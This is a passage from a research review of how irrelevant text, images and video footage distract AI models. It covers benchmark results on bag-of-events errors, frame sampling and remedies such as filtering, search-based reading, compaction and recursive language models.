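with both quantities in percent. At 90 percent accuracy, the formula predicts a loss of about 4 percent, and at 50 percent accuracy a loss of 14. The researchers then reduced the resolution of the images to make the same models less accurate. The loss rose in line with the formula, so differences in size or training between models can't be the whole explanation.

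Lucky guesses may account for part of this relationship. A model with 46 percent accuracy on four-option questions probably guessed many of its correct answers, and almost any change to the input could change a guess. But the content of the captions also matters. When Zhou and colleagues replaced each caption with the same words in random order, a caption for a different image, or empty filler of the same length, the models always lost fewer correct answers than with the original captions.

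Answers that have a small margin before a caption is added are more likely to change afterward. For each question that a model answered correctly from the image alone, Zhou and colleagues measured the gap between the right option and the best wrong one, then added the caption. When a question whose answer changed was paired with one whose answer didn't, the changed one had the smaller margin about 87 percent of the time on the main set and 92 percent on a second set made from existing question collections. This agrees with the pattern in yes-or-no questions, although the caption's content still affects whether an answer with a small margin changes.

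The researchers also estimated which option the model favoured at each layer. It favoured none of them until somewhere between 45 and 89 percent of the way through the network, depending on the model, when it settled abruptly on one. When the caption misled the model, the model settled on the wrong answer, with no sign that it had favoured the right one earlier.

Irrelevant images can also interfere with questions about text. This almost never happened in the main set, but the text questions there were so easy that every model got at least 99 percent of them right. With harder reading questions in the second set, four of the seven models lost more correct answers when an irrelevant image was added than they did when an irrelevant caption was added to questions about pictures. The two Qwen2.5-VL models showed the opposite pattern, and InternVL3 showed no clear difference. Models were generally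 easier to distract in the medium they understood less well.

### Do commercial models resist irrelevant text better?

The tempting captions give some evidence that commercial models are harder to mislead than open ones, although the best open models did about as well. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9.1 and 11.7 percent of their correct answers, while the seven open models lost an average of 27.4 percent. That average includes some old and weak models, and the two best open models lost only 11.3 percent each. With only 125 captions, the commercial figures rest on about a dozen changed answers per model, so the differences among the best four are too small to rank them.

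In a test with much longer text, an older commercial model was no more resistant to distraction than two open models. Chen, Chakka and colleagues (2025), in *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others*, asked models what they could see or hear in short video clips, then added 10,000 random text tokens after the question. Accuracy fell by roughly 15 to 20 percent in the open models, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and VideoLLaMA2, and by a similar amount in Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite. That was one of Google's smaller models at the time, so the result is weak evidence about Gemini 4. Random tokens are also a poor substitute for real documents.

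A very short false caption lowered Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's accuracy far more than the 10,000 random tokens did. The model identified what was visible in 76.7 percent of clips without added text, 63.7 percent with the random tokens, and 37.8 percent with a short false caption such as "Vehicle".

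## What goes wrong in long videos?

Models tend to answer fewer questions correctly as videos get longer, but the tests that show this decline provide little evidence that distraction causes it. A long video reaches a model as a limited number of still frames, often many seconds apart, so the model may never receive the moment that a question is about. Models also misread many of the frames they do receive. The clearest case of distraction is a different error, in which a model links a person in one part of a video with something from an unrelated part. This happens in short videos too. In a 2026 test, eleven open models made this mistake on an average of 24 to 30 percent of the questions designed to provoke it, and GPT-5.5 did so on 4 to 6 percent.

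### How many tokens an hour of video takes

Sampling one frame per second from an hour of video gives 3,600 frames. GPT-6 Astra uses 1,229 tokens for a 1024×1024 image, so the hour would take about 4.4 million tokens, almost five times the model's maximum input. Only about 750 frames of that size would fit, or one every 4.8 seconds.

Developers can fit in more frames by using fewer tokens for each. In one *Video-HolmesV2* experiment, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) allowed at most 128 tokens per frame. (This is Zhaoyang Wei's group, not the one behind CLBench-V.) At that limit, an hour of video at one frame per second would take 460,800 tokens, half of Astra's maximum input, but each frame would have only about a tenth as many tokens to represent small print or a face in a crowd. The experiment used at most 256 frames per video, or about 33,000 tokens.

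Speech supplied as text takes far fewer tokens than video frames. At 150 words a minute, subtitles for an hour of continuous talk take roughly 12,000 tokens, about as many as ten full-size frames. Some models, called omni-modal, also take the soundtrack itself, which a separate encoder converts into tokens.

### Events that fall between two frames

When frames are evenly spaced, the chance that at least one catches a brief event is the length of the event divided by the gap between frames. *VideoOdyssey* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 100 videos averaging 109 minutes. At that length, 128 frames are 51 seconds apart, so a two-second event has about a 4 percent chance of appearing in the input at all. Doubling the number of frames raises the chance to about 8 percent.

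*Moment-Video* (Xiaolin Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem by testing 34 models on 1,000 mostly short videos, each with one question about a brief event, such as a ball changing direction. The researchers timed the events in 300 of the videos. Half of those events lasted 0.54 seconds or less, and 98 percent lasted no more than two seconds. ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Pro had the highest accuracy of the models, 39.6 percent, while people scored 84.3 percent on a sample of the questions. Seed's lead depended on how its own software prepared the video. When the researchers instead supplied one frame per second, up to 64 frames, its accuracy fell to 24.0 percent.

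For the same 300 videos, two people judged whether the frames each model had received contained enough evidence to answer the question.

| Model | Frames per second | Videos with enough evidence | Accuracy on those videos | Accuracy on all 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 65 | 38.5% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | 253 | 35.6% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1 | 69 | 31.9% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 8 | 291 | 31.6% | 30.7% |
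| Gemma 4 31B | 1 | 69 | 29.0% | 20.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8 | 278 | 25.5% | 25.3% |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 1 | 69 | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 8 | 278 | 21.2% | 20.7% |

At one frame per second, more than three-quarters of the videos lacked enough evidence to answer the question. At eight frames per second, nearly all had enough evidence for the open models, but the models still got about two-thirds or more of the questions about those videos wrong. Missing evidence is therefore a serious problem at low frame rates, but it isn't the only reason the models fail.

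The scoring somewhat understates the models' ability, because a multiple-choice answer counted only if the model chose it under every order of the options. But the main cause of the low scores is probably weak perception. Half of the videos in the full set last about eight seconds or less, so they contain little unrelated material to distract a model. On the 43 questions for which the researchers could supply every frame of the video, the three models tested this way answered only 5, 9 and 13 correctly.

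Models also have difficulty finding the right moment in a video. When Liu and colleagues asked three models to give the start and end times of the events needed to answer each question, the models located all of the events for at most 10 percent of the questions. Their accuracy was 13 to 16 points higher on those questions than on the rest. Those questions may have been easier, so the difference doesn't prove that better localization would improve the other answers.

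### An advertisement in the middle of a documentary

To show that unrelated footage distracts a model, an experimenter needs questions that the model would get right without it. *Pop-Up Distractions Reveal Bag-of-Events Behavior in Video Large Language Models* (Chew, Honcharenko and colleagues, 2026) uses a test called DistractionBench for this. One example is a documentary about the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, interrupted by a McDonald's advertisement. No frame shows Tyson eating, but a model that connects him with the food in the advertisement will say he is eating McDonald's.

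Chew and colleagues call this a bag-of-events error. The name comes from "bag of words", a way of representing a sentence that keeps its words but loses track of which belongs with which. DistractionBench uses three types of question to separate such errors from a general habit of answering "yes" or "no":

| Type of question | Example | Right answer | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
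| Bag-of-events | Is Tyson having McDonald's? | No | Mixing unrelated parts of the video, or a habit of saying "yes" |
| Yes-bias | Is Tyson having ramen? | No | A habit of saying "yes", since no ramen appears anywhere |
| No-bias | Is Tyson explaining concepts of black holes? | Yes | Missing what is there, or a habit of saying "no" |

The test has 6,618 questions about 1,306 videos. In 256 of the videos, the researchers inserted an advertisement at a random point, after discarding pairs of ads and videos whose subjects were too similar. Another 150 are YouTube videos in which the creators included their own sponsored segments, most of which last one to two minutes.

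The other 900 consist of action clips joined end to end, half with two clips and half with five. A typical question is whether the person in one clip is doing what the person in another clip does. Where possible, the researchers matched the people by gender so that a model couldn't rely on stereotypes about who does what.

The table shows the percentage of wrong answers. The models had to reason step by step about the events before answering "yes" or "no". Guessing would produce 50 percent wrong answers.

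| Videos | Open models: bag-of-events | Open models: yes-bias | Open models: no-bias | GPT-5.5: bag-of-events | People: bag-of-events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted advertisements | 26.5% | 12.2% | 7.3% | 5.1% | 0% |
| Natural advertisements | 30.2% | 12.4% | 12.9% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Two joined clips | 23.9% | 8.9% | 11.9% | 5.2% | 3.3% |
| Five joined clips | 27.1% | 11.6% | 16.9% | 5.9% | 3.3% |

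The open models wrongly said "yes" 14 to 18 percentage points more often when the object or action appeared elsewhere in the video than when it didn't appear at all. A habit of saying "yes" should affect both types of question equally, so the difference is good evidence of mixing. It was in the same direction in 43 of the 44 combinations of model and video group. The exception was Qwen3-VL-8B with inserted advertisements, where the two error rates were practically equal.

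GPT-5.5, which worked as an agent, had a far lower rate of bag-of-events errors than the average open model, though still higher than its 1 to 2 percent on the yes-bias questions. The human scores come from a sample of 270 questions, with the majority answer of three viewers counted as one response. An error rate of 3.3 percent therefore represents about one wrong answer in 30, so the gap between GPT-5.5 and people is uncertain.

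Joining two clips produced nearly as many errors as inserting an advertisement into a long video, so this kind of mistake doesn't require a long input. This fits the finding that a few extra still images can change a model's answer about a picture.

The way the researchers chose frames may have inflated the number of errors. If a model accepted only 32 frames or fewer, they took at least a quarter of them from the advertisement, because evenly spaced frames could have missed it. The advertisement therefore made up a larger share of the model's input than of the full video. The rule applied to Gemma 4 31B, which still made few errors, and to both LLaVA-OneVision models, which made many.

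### Models that deny what is there

A model that answered "no" to everything would never make a bag-of-events error, so the error rate needs to be read together with the rate of wrong denials. These are the results for some of the open models on videos with natural advertisements:

| Model | Bag-of-events errors | Wrong denials (no-bias) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.3% | 36.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.3% | 9.3% |
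| Molmo2-8B | 16.0% | 10.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 28.0% | 7.3% |
| Molmo2-4B | 42.7% | 2.0% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 50.0% | 0.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 59.3% | 50.7% |

Qwen3-VL-8B looks better than GPT-5.5 on the first measure, but it denied more than a third of the events that did happen. Models with fewer bag-of-events errors generally denied more real events, though not always. Gemma did fairly well on both measures, while the smallest LLaVA-OneVision model was close to guessing on both.

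GPT-5.5 wrongly denied 15.7 percent of the facts in videos with inserted advertisements, compared with about 4 to 5 percent in the other groups. It received only 16 frames per video. In a long video, the moment that shows a fact could easily fall between two frames, so many of these denials may be due to missing evidence.

### Why more frames don't prevent mixing

Chew and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B with between 8 and 256 frames. With more frames, the model wrongly denied fewer facts, but its bag-of-events errors didn't decline, which suggests that missing evidence doesn't cause them. On videos with natural advertisements, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Molmo2-4B made more of these errors with more frames, probably because they also saw more of the advertisement.

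In the videos with five joined clips, the models also mixed up people and actions more often when the two relevant clips were closer together. The other two types of error depended much less on distance.

Chew and colleagues suspect the cause is a common design in which an image encoder that receives no further training passes its output to a language model. They think this design represents a video as a collection of visual facts without recording who did what and when. Several of the worst models use it, but the researchers didn't test their explanation by changing the design. The design is also unlikely to be the whole cause, because Molmo2-4B made bag-of-events errors on 51.6 percent of the questions about inserted advertisements, while Molmo2-8B, from the same family, made them on only 13.0 percent.

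Models don't treat a video strictly as a bag of frames, because the order of the frames affects their accuracy. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the frames in *Moment-Video*, Gemma 4 31B's accuracy fell from 24.4 to 19.2 percent. Most of the loss was on counting questions, where its score fell from 17.2 to 8.1 percent. On questions about whether a brief event had occurred, its score rose slightly, from 32.6 to 34.1 percent. Gemma evidently uses the order of frames for some tasks but doesn't need it to detect a brief event.

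### Lower scores on longer videos

Several other tests compare accuracy across videos of different lengths. None of them includes GPT-6, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the newest models do.

*Video-HolmesV2* has the largest differences between long videos. It has about 4,000 questions on 784 films and television episodes, meant to require both picture and sound. The table shows each model's accuracy averaged across genres.

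| Length of video | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-VL-235B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 minutes | 82.8% | 70.3% | 58.2% |
| 20–30 minutes | 77.0% | 59.1% | 48.1% |
| 30–60 minutes | 77.7% | 63.8% | 46.5% |
| 60–150 minutes | 66.5% | 43.9% | 38.5% |

Wei and colleagues attribute the decline to attention dilution, but they didn't measure attention in this comparison. The questions also differ between the groups. For short films, an AI model wrote questions directly from the video. For films of more than an hour, it started from viewers' comments that two other models had rated highly for logical depth, with the stated aim of making the questions difficult. The questions about the longest films are therefore probably the hardest, apart from any effect of length. Gemini and Qwen3-VL also did slightly better on 30- to 60-minute episodes than on 20- to 30-minute films, which doesn't suggest that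 scores simply fall as length increases.

Part of the decline is probably because the models see too few frames. GPT-4o received at most 50 frames, or one every 52 seconds in a video of average length. In a separate experiment, increasing the number of frames from 32 to 256 raised Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy from 36.8 to 40.9 percent. If extra frames mainly acted as distractors, accuracy should have fallen.

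A right answer doesn't show that a model found the evidence. Wei and colleagues also asked models to describe the evidence and say when it appeared. Qwen3-VL-235B answered 55.1 percent of the reasoning questions correctly but scored only 8.5 out of 100 for its evidence. In one case, it chose the right answer about a crime drama while citing police sirens and a scene that weren't in the video. The researchers think it had learned the plot during training.

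In *Moment-Video*, average accuracy across the models was 22.0 percent for videos of 10 to 20 seconds, 12.0 percent for those of one to three minutes and 4.2 percent for longer ones. The last two groups contain only 20 and 21 videos. Seed-2.0-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro each got one of the 21 longest right, so one more correct answer would have doubled their scores.

The frames were also further apart in the longer videos. In the tests at eight frames per second, most models received at most 128 frames, a limit that a video reaches after 16 seconds. With 128 frames, a three-minute video has one frame every 1.4 seconds, and most of the events in the test are shorter than that. Some of the decline must therefore come from events that no frame captured.

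### How much of the video the answer depends on

The videos in *VideoOdyssey* all last more than an hour, so the paper compares questions by how much continuous video a person must watch to answer them. Naming an object may require a few seconds of video, while counting a man's appearances in surveillance footage may require the whole recording.

With 128 frames, Qwen3-VL-235B scored 41.0 percent on questions that required a stretch of video under 30 seconds long and 31.4 percent when the stretch was over an hour. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no such decline, scoring 47.1 and 50.4 percent. People's accuracy fell from 90.7 to 74.5 percent, so questions about long stretches are harder for them too. Scores also vary by question type. Counting and ordering events require the longest stretches, about half an hour on average, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 34.2 percent on counting and 70.8 percent on ordering.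 The mix of question types could therefore raise or lower the score for a given stretch length.

He and colleagues tested whether models had trouble searching long videos by giving some models only the stretch that contained the answer. Accuracy rose by more than 20 points for stretches under 30 seconds. They interpret this as a failure to find the relevant moment in a long video, but the frames sampled from the full video could also have lacked the evidence. At one frame every 51 seconds, a stretch of less than 30 seconds appears in one frame at most. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, because cutting the video down both removes irrelevant footage and makes room for many more frames of the relevant part.

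For stretches over 15 minutes, the same cut often didn't improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it. If irrelevant footage had been the main obstacle, removing it should have helped. These models seem to have had more trouble combining many pieces of evidence than ignoring the rest of the video.

The better evidence of distraction in this test comes from sound and subtitles. Adding either to the full video lowered Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy, but adding them to just the relevant part raised it. The speech in that part evidently helped the model, while hours of other speech distracted it. The effect depends on the model, since sound helped Gemini 2.5 Pro more with the full video than with the relevant part.

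### Subtitles that almost close the gap

*DATAVISTA* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 6,775 questions about 961 videos that present data through animated charts and narration. The videos last from 28 seconds to 15 minutes. Each model received the same number of frames, 50, from every video, without sound. Keeping the number of frames constant makes a decline in performance on longer videos easier to interpret.

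GPT-5 answered 68.3 percent of the questions correctly for the shortest group of videos and 59.4 percent for videos longer than nine minutes. With subtitles, its score stayed the same for the shortest videos but rose to 66.9 percent for the longest, narrowing the gap from 8.9 points to 1.4.

Input length can't explain the original gap between short and long videos, because both were represented by the same number of frames. In a nine-minute video, those frames are about 11 seconds apart, so whole charts can appear and disappear between them. Subtitles cover the narration without such gaps, and adding them raised accuracy even though they made the input longer, especially for the longest videos. Missing information is therefore a better explanation for GPT-5's decline than distraction, although the long and short videos also have different questions.

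Subtitles raised overall accuracy by a median of 3.1 points across the 19 models, but the small model InternVL3.5-4B lost about four points with them.

Subtitles help less when the difficulty is reading a chart. Xie and colleagues examined 120 wrong answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave when it had both frames and subtitles. They classified 47.5 percent as perception errors, which the model made even though the relevant frames were in the input. In one, it read the Nintendo Wii's sales in its first three years as 45 million instead of about 20 million. Another 42.5 percent were reasoning errors, in which the model often read the chart correctly but misjudged whether the figures supported a claim. In the remaining 10 percent, the model didn't follow the question, for instance by answering about the wrong period.

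## What reduces distraction, and at what cost?

When a question depends on a small part of a long input, the best-supported remedy is to let the model search the input and read only what it needs. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026), an Nvidia study, tested this with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Searching matched or beat reading the whole input on nearly every test, usually at a lower price. It works much less well when the answer depends on almost every line. Researchers have tried changes to training and attention mainly on open models with 30 billion parameters or fewer. None of these experiments includes GPT-6, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

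### Filtering the input

A filter removes passages before the model reads them, usually by keeping only the best search results. The most important passages to remove are those that compete with the right answer, like the false codes in Liu's retrieval test, but search systems tend to rank such passages highly. *UNREAL* (2026) kept the passage with the answer in the input and added either retrieved or random distractors. The retrieved distractors lowered scores on NoLiMa more than the random ones did, and the gap grew with the number of passages. Still, on LOFT, another test of long inputs, every filtered version scored higher than the full input.

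The selective cut removed only filler and kept all the evidence, so Arjmandi treats its gains as an upper limit on what filtering can achieve. By that measure, filtering could do little to improve the strongest models' results on BABILong.

Real filters also drop evidence. Suppose there are 100 questions, each with 100 passages, one of which contains the answer. A model that reads all the passages gets 80 questions right. With a filter that keeps ten passages per question, the model is correct 95 percent of the time when the right passage is kept and 10 percent of the time, from memory or by luck, when it isn't.

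- If the filter drops the right passage for 5 questions, the model gets 0.95 × 95 + 0.10 × 5 ≈ 91 right, a gain of 11.
- If the filter drops it for 30 questions, the model gets 0.95 × 70 + 0.10 × 30 ≈ 70 right, a loss of 10.

The filter breaks even when the share of questions that lose their evidence is

d = (F − U) / (F − M)

where F is the accuracy when the filter keeps the evidence, U the accuracy without a filter and M the accuracy when the evidence is missing. Here d is 15/85, or about 18 percent. For a stronger model that scores 93 percent without a filter, d is only 2/85, or about 2 percent. The better a model copes with distractors, the less often a filter can afford to drop the evidence.

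Search systems often miss more than that. *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?* (2026) tested several on BRIGHT, a search test that covers subjects such as biology and economics. When the systems searched whole web pages, the best one's top ten results contained 69.6 percent of the relevant documents. A question can have several relevant documents and may not need them all, so this doesn't mean that 30 percent of questions would fail.

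The formula also helps explain why researchers give conflicting advice. Gao and colleagues recommend precision (letting few distractors through) over recall (rarely missing evidence), because a small share of hard negatives badly hurt the models they tested. Ghaffari and colleagues found that removing competitors helps only if the required evidence stays in. The more distractors hurt a model, the more precision matters relative to recall.

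A common compromise is to search in two stages. *Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles* (2026) first collects a broad set of paragraphs and then ranks them again more carefully to choose a few. The second stage can't recover a paragraph that the first one missed.

### Reordering passages and choosing frames

Reordering puts the most promising passages at the start or end without removing any, so no evidence is lost. It takes little computation but gains little. Cuconasu and colleagues found no order of search results significantly better than a random one. Better evidence supports repeating the task at the end of the input, which nearly restored normal scores in the experiment that put maths problems in the middle.

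For video, the software can choose frames to suit the question. *Factorized Context Attention* (Eltahir, Eyad and colleagues, 2026) describes GridProbe, an earlier method from the same group. GridProbe arranges 144 evenly spaced frames in a 12-by-12 grid. The model answers the question 24 times, once for each row of 12 consecutive frames and once for each column, which contains every twelfth frame. If the evidence is in one frame, that frame's row and column should both favour the right answer. The model then reads the most promising frames together and gives its final answer.

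GridProbe raised the accuracy of InternVL3.5-2B on LongVideoBench from 46.4 to 56.1 percent, but took about twice as long. It lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 62.7 to 60.2 percent. The 144 sampled frames nearly filled InternVL's context window but fit easily into Qwen's, so the method seems to help mainly when a model is near its context limit. GridProbe also can't detect an event that happened between two sampled frames.

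### Instructions and longer reasoning

Telling a model what to ignore takes the least effort of any remedy, but it is one of the least effective. *Lost in the Noise* tested a prompt format designed to help models find what they need among many documents. With hard negatives in the input, the format raised the average score of Qwen3-4B from 24.6 to 25.0, that of Qwen3-30B from 41.6 to 42.2, and that of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B from 6.3 to 14.4. When the distractor was an unrelated chat history, the format lowered all three scores. In the experiment with extra images, naming the right image also recovered little of the performance Qwen2.5-VL lost.

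More reasoning can reduce distraction or increase it. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) told models that they had an apple and an orange, added up to five irrelevant mathematical statements or pieces of Python code, and then asked how many fruits they had. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it reasoned little or not at all. As its reasoning budget rose, its accuracy fell to 85–90 percent with the mathematical statements and to about 80 percent with the code. OpenAI's o3 was steadier with the statements, and its accuracy with the code improved as its budget rose. In the reasoning that Gema and colleagues read, models often considered the simple answer and then returned to the distractors.

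With five statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70 percent in its shortest responses to 30 percent in its longest, but only when the experimenters left the length of reasoning up to the model. When they set the budget, its accuracy didn't change significantly, so the long reasoning may have been a symptom of confusion rather than its cause. The evidence that longer reasoning causes errors is stronger for Opus 4, because its accuracy also fell when the experimenters set the budget.

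Extra reasoning did not cause this harm on ordinary school maths or on GSM-IC, the test with one irrelevant sentence. It also reduced the effect of position in Li and colleagues' experiment. The models that read Shakespeare before an olympiad problem did worse partly because they checked their work less. Limiting reasoning to avoid distraction could therefore hurt performance on hard problems more than it helps on easy ones.

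### Summarising the work so far

Most of an agent's history soon becomes irrelevant. In a procedure called compaction, the agent works normally until its history reaches a set length, such as 36,000 tokens. The software then prompts the model to write a short brief and starts a new conversation with only the original task and the brief.

Belcak and colleagues found that the best briefs contained a nearly word-for-word copy of the task, the current step and plan, and the facts needed for the remaining work, rather than an even-handed summary of what had happened.

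The table shows the percentage of tasks completed with the full history and with compaction that kept each conversation under 48,000 or 16,000 tokens.

| Test | Opus 4.5: full history | 48,000 limit | 16,000 limit | GPT-5.6 Sol: full history | 48,000 limit | 16,000 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 70.0% | 73.6% | 68.8% | 84.4% | 88.8% | 84.6% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 66.3% | 68.0% | 64.3% | 79.3% | 80.0% | 77.7% |
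| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 47.2% | 50.6% | 48.3% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 85.4% |
| FRAMES (facts from several articles) | 81.0% | 79.7% | 79.6% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 87.1% |

Compaction changed most scores by only a few points, but both models did worse on FRAMES at every limit. FRAMES questions combine facts from up to 15 Wikipedia articles, so a brief is more likely to leave out something the model needs later.

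The median full history in these tests was only 10,000 to 32,000 tokens, so at the 48,000-token limit the typical run never triggered a compaction. Some of the gains are therefore probably due to chance, and the results are weak evidence about agents whose histories reach hundreds of thousands of tokens.

The savings on these tasks are also partly hypothetical. Belcak and colleagues estimate that compaction cuts costs by a factor of 2.2 to 8.8, but this assumes that AI companies charge less for short contexts, which are cheaper to serve. At actual list prices, the cost of running SWE-bench Verified fell from $420 to between $296 and $380 for Opus, but rose from $168 to between $184 and $203 for GPT. GPT produced more output with compaction, and output tokens are the most expensive.

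Frequent compaction can also severely reduce a model's performance. Qwen3 Coder Next solved 53.0 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified with its full history and 3.6 percent at the 16,000 limit, mostly because it wrote so much that it had little room to make progress between compactions. A brief of fixed length also can't preserve everything. Belcak and colleagues give the example of an agent that records coin tosses and must later report one of them. They solve this by saving the full history in a file that the agent can search.

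### Searching the input instead of reading it

The same study stored long documents as files. The model received the question and a list of files, searched them with standard commands, and read at most 8,000 characters at a time. For one question about consumer law, it searched four documents totaling 404,000 characters and found the passage it needed in 28 lines of one report.

The table compares this with giving the model the whole input. Where the experiment included several limits, it shows the best result.

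| Test | Opus 4.5: whole input | Opus 4.5: searching | GPT-5.6 Sol: whole input | GPT-5.6 Sol: searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2 | 68.0% | 67.6% | 70.8% | 72.6% |
| LOONG (reports, legal cases, papers) | 70.1% | 80.2% | 79.3% | 84.6% |
| AA-LCR (reasoning across documents) | 65.0% | 84.0% | 82.0% | 83.0% |
| RULER | 62.5% | 95.7% | 65.5% | 96.4% |
| BABILong | 67.1% | 92.0% | 70.7% | 94.0% |

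The largest gains are the least informative, because the models may not have received all of the longest inputs. The RULER inputs were 256,000 and 500,000 tokens long, and Opus 4.5's window is 200,000. GPT-5.6 Sol has a much larger window, but it processed an average of only about 126,000 tokens per BABILong question. The five input lengths ranged from 64,000 to a million tokens, so the average should have been at least twice as high if the questions were evenly divided among them.

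LOONG and AA-LCR are more realistic, but on both, the models wrote much more before answering when they searched. On AA-LCR, they produced about 3,000 tokens per question when searching, versus fewer than 500 with the whole input. Some of Opus's 19-point gain may come from this extra writing. On LongBench v2, Opus wrote about the same amount either way, and its accuracy hardly changed. The study is therefore good evidence that searching can be as accurate as reading the whole input, but weaker evidence that it is more accurate.

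Searching saved money on most of these tests. At list prices, the cost of running LOONG fell from $1,368 to about $500 with Opus and from $1,090 to about $250 with GPT.

Keyword search depends on guessing words that appear in the text. Belcak and colleagues attribute the perfect scores on Kamradt's needle test to the needles and questions sharing words or common synonyms. They didn't test NoLiMa, where a search for "Dresden" would miss the sentence about the Semper Opera House, which is in Dresden.

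### When the answer depends on every line

Some questions depend on nearly all of the input, so there is no single relevant passage to find. In OOLONG, the model has to classify nearly every entry in a long list and combine the results. A harder version, OOLONG-Pairs, has questions about pairs of entries. The number of pairs grows with the square of the list's length, so 1,000 entries form almost 500,000 pairs.

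*Recursive Language Models* (Alex Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) introduces a method that can handle such tasks. (Alex Zhang did not work on the 2026 experiment that moved maths problems to the middle.) The software stores the input as a variable in a Python program and gives the main model only basic information about it, such as its length and opening words. The model then writes code that examines the input, cuts it into pieces and sends them to other models in a loop. With 1,000 entries, for example, the code could have another model classify 50 at a time, then save and count the labels itself.

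These scores are for GPT-5, with the smaller GPT-5-mini processing the pieces. With one level of recursion, the main model can call other models, and with three levels, those models can make further calls.

| Method | Questions about code (up to 4.2 million tokens) | Questions about 1,000 documents (6–11 million) | OOLONG (131,000) | OOLONG-Pairs (32,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
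| Compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Coding agent with the input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive model, one level | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Recursive model, three levels | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

GPT-5 alone scored zero on the 1,000 documents because they didn't fit in its context window. When the task was to find information, a coding agent with access to the file did as well as the recursive method, which agrees with the Nvidia results. The agent scored only 4.8 on OOLONG-Pairs, though that test has just 20 questions.

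The compaction scores are weak evidence against summarising. Both OOLONG inputs fit into GPT-5's window, and the compaction agent cost about as much as GPT-5 alone, so it may not have summarised anything. Summarising is still likely to lose needed information, because a summary has to leave out entries before it is clear which ones the task requires.

The recursive method's costs are hard to predict. Its typical run was cheaper than a run of GPT-5 alone, but some runs continued for a long time without finding an answer. On OOLONG, it cost an average of 43 cents per question (with a standard deviation of 85 cents), compared with 14 cents for GPT-5 alone. It consistently outperformed GPT-5 only on inputs longer than about 16,000 tokens.

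The method also requires a model that programs reliably. Qwen3-Coder-480B made more syntax errors than GPT-5, and its OOLONG score fell from 48 to 26 when Zhang and colleagues allowed a second level of recursion. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the main experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 and reported that unnecessary calls led to badly formatted output, long delays and very high token use.

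### Training with distractors

A developer can also train a model on questions that come with distractors. *Lost in the Noise* compares three ways of doing this. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In reinforcement learning, it receives a reward for answering correctly. The third method adds a reward for quoting or paraphrasing the helpful part of the input while reasoning.

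The table shows average scores on 11 tests with hard negatives.

| Model | No extra training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reward for the right answer | Additional reward for the right source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.6 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning made both Qwen models much worse, which the paper attributes to the loss of abilities they had learned earlier. Rewarding the right source worked best for all three models, but the largest one gained less than three points. The averages are harmonic means, which depend heavily on the lowest scores. Much of the Llama model's improvement comes from one customer-service test, where its score rose from 0.8 to 7.2.

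The paper's largest reported gain for Qwen3-4B, 55 percent with random documents, seems to come from a calculation error. The 11 scores behind it have a harmonic mean of 44.6 instead of the stated 55.5, which makes the gain about 25 percent.

Supervised training isn't always harmful. Huynh and colleagues' training with distractor images made Qwen2.5-VL more accurate both with and without distractors.

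### Changing how attention works

Sharper attention helped when Gollapudi and colleagues trained a model with it, but not when Gao and colleagues applied it to a model that was already trained. Masking selected attention heads can help an already trained model, but only if someone first marks the irrelevant text.

Differential attention computes two sets of softmax weights and subtracts one from the other. If both sets give an unneeded token 1 percent of the weight, the subtraction removes that weight. A hard negative that gets much more weight in the first set than in the second would keep most of its influence.

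Sparse attention makes each token attend to only some of the others. Developers use it mainly to save time and memory. *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a design that, in a model with 1.9 billion parameters, reduces stored data by 73.7 percent at 128,000 tokens and reads the input 2.16 times as fast as full attention. In Eltahir and colleagues' experiments, a sparse method called XAttention let Qwen3-4B start answering a question about a novel after 24 seconds instead of 42. The model's accuracy was 65.9 percent, versus 65.5 percent with full attention, so ignoring many tokens didn't make it noticeably less distracted.

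### Factorized Context Attention

Factorized Context Attention uses the same grid as GridProbe but works inside the model. GridProbe processes every frame twice for each question, once in its row and once in its column. Factorized Context Attention processes the input once, row by row, and stores the resulting keys and values. It then runs a separate copy of the question for each row and column, and each copy can attend only to that row or column. Finally, the model rereads the most promising blocks together.

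The method can also read inputs longer than the context window. The block in row i and column j starts at position

(i + j − 2) · σ

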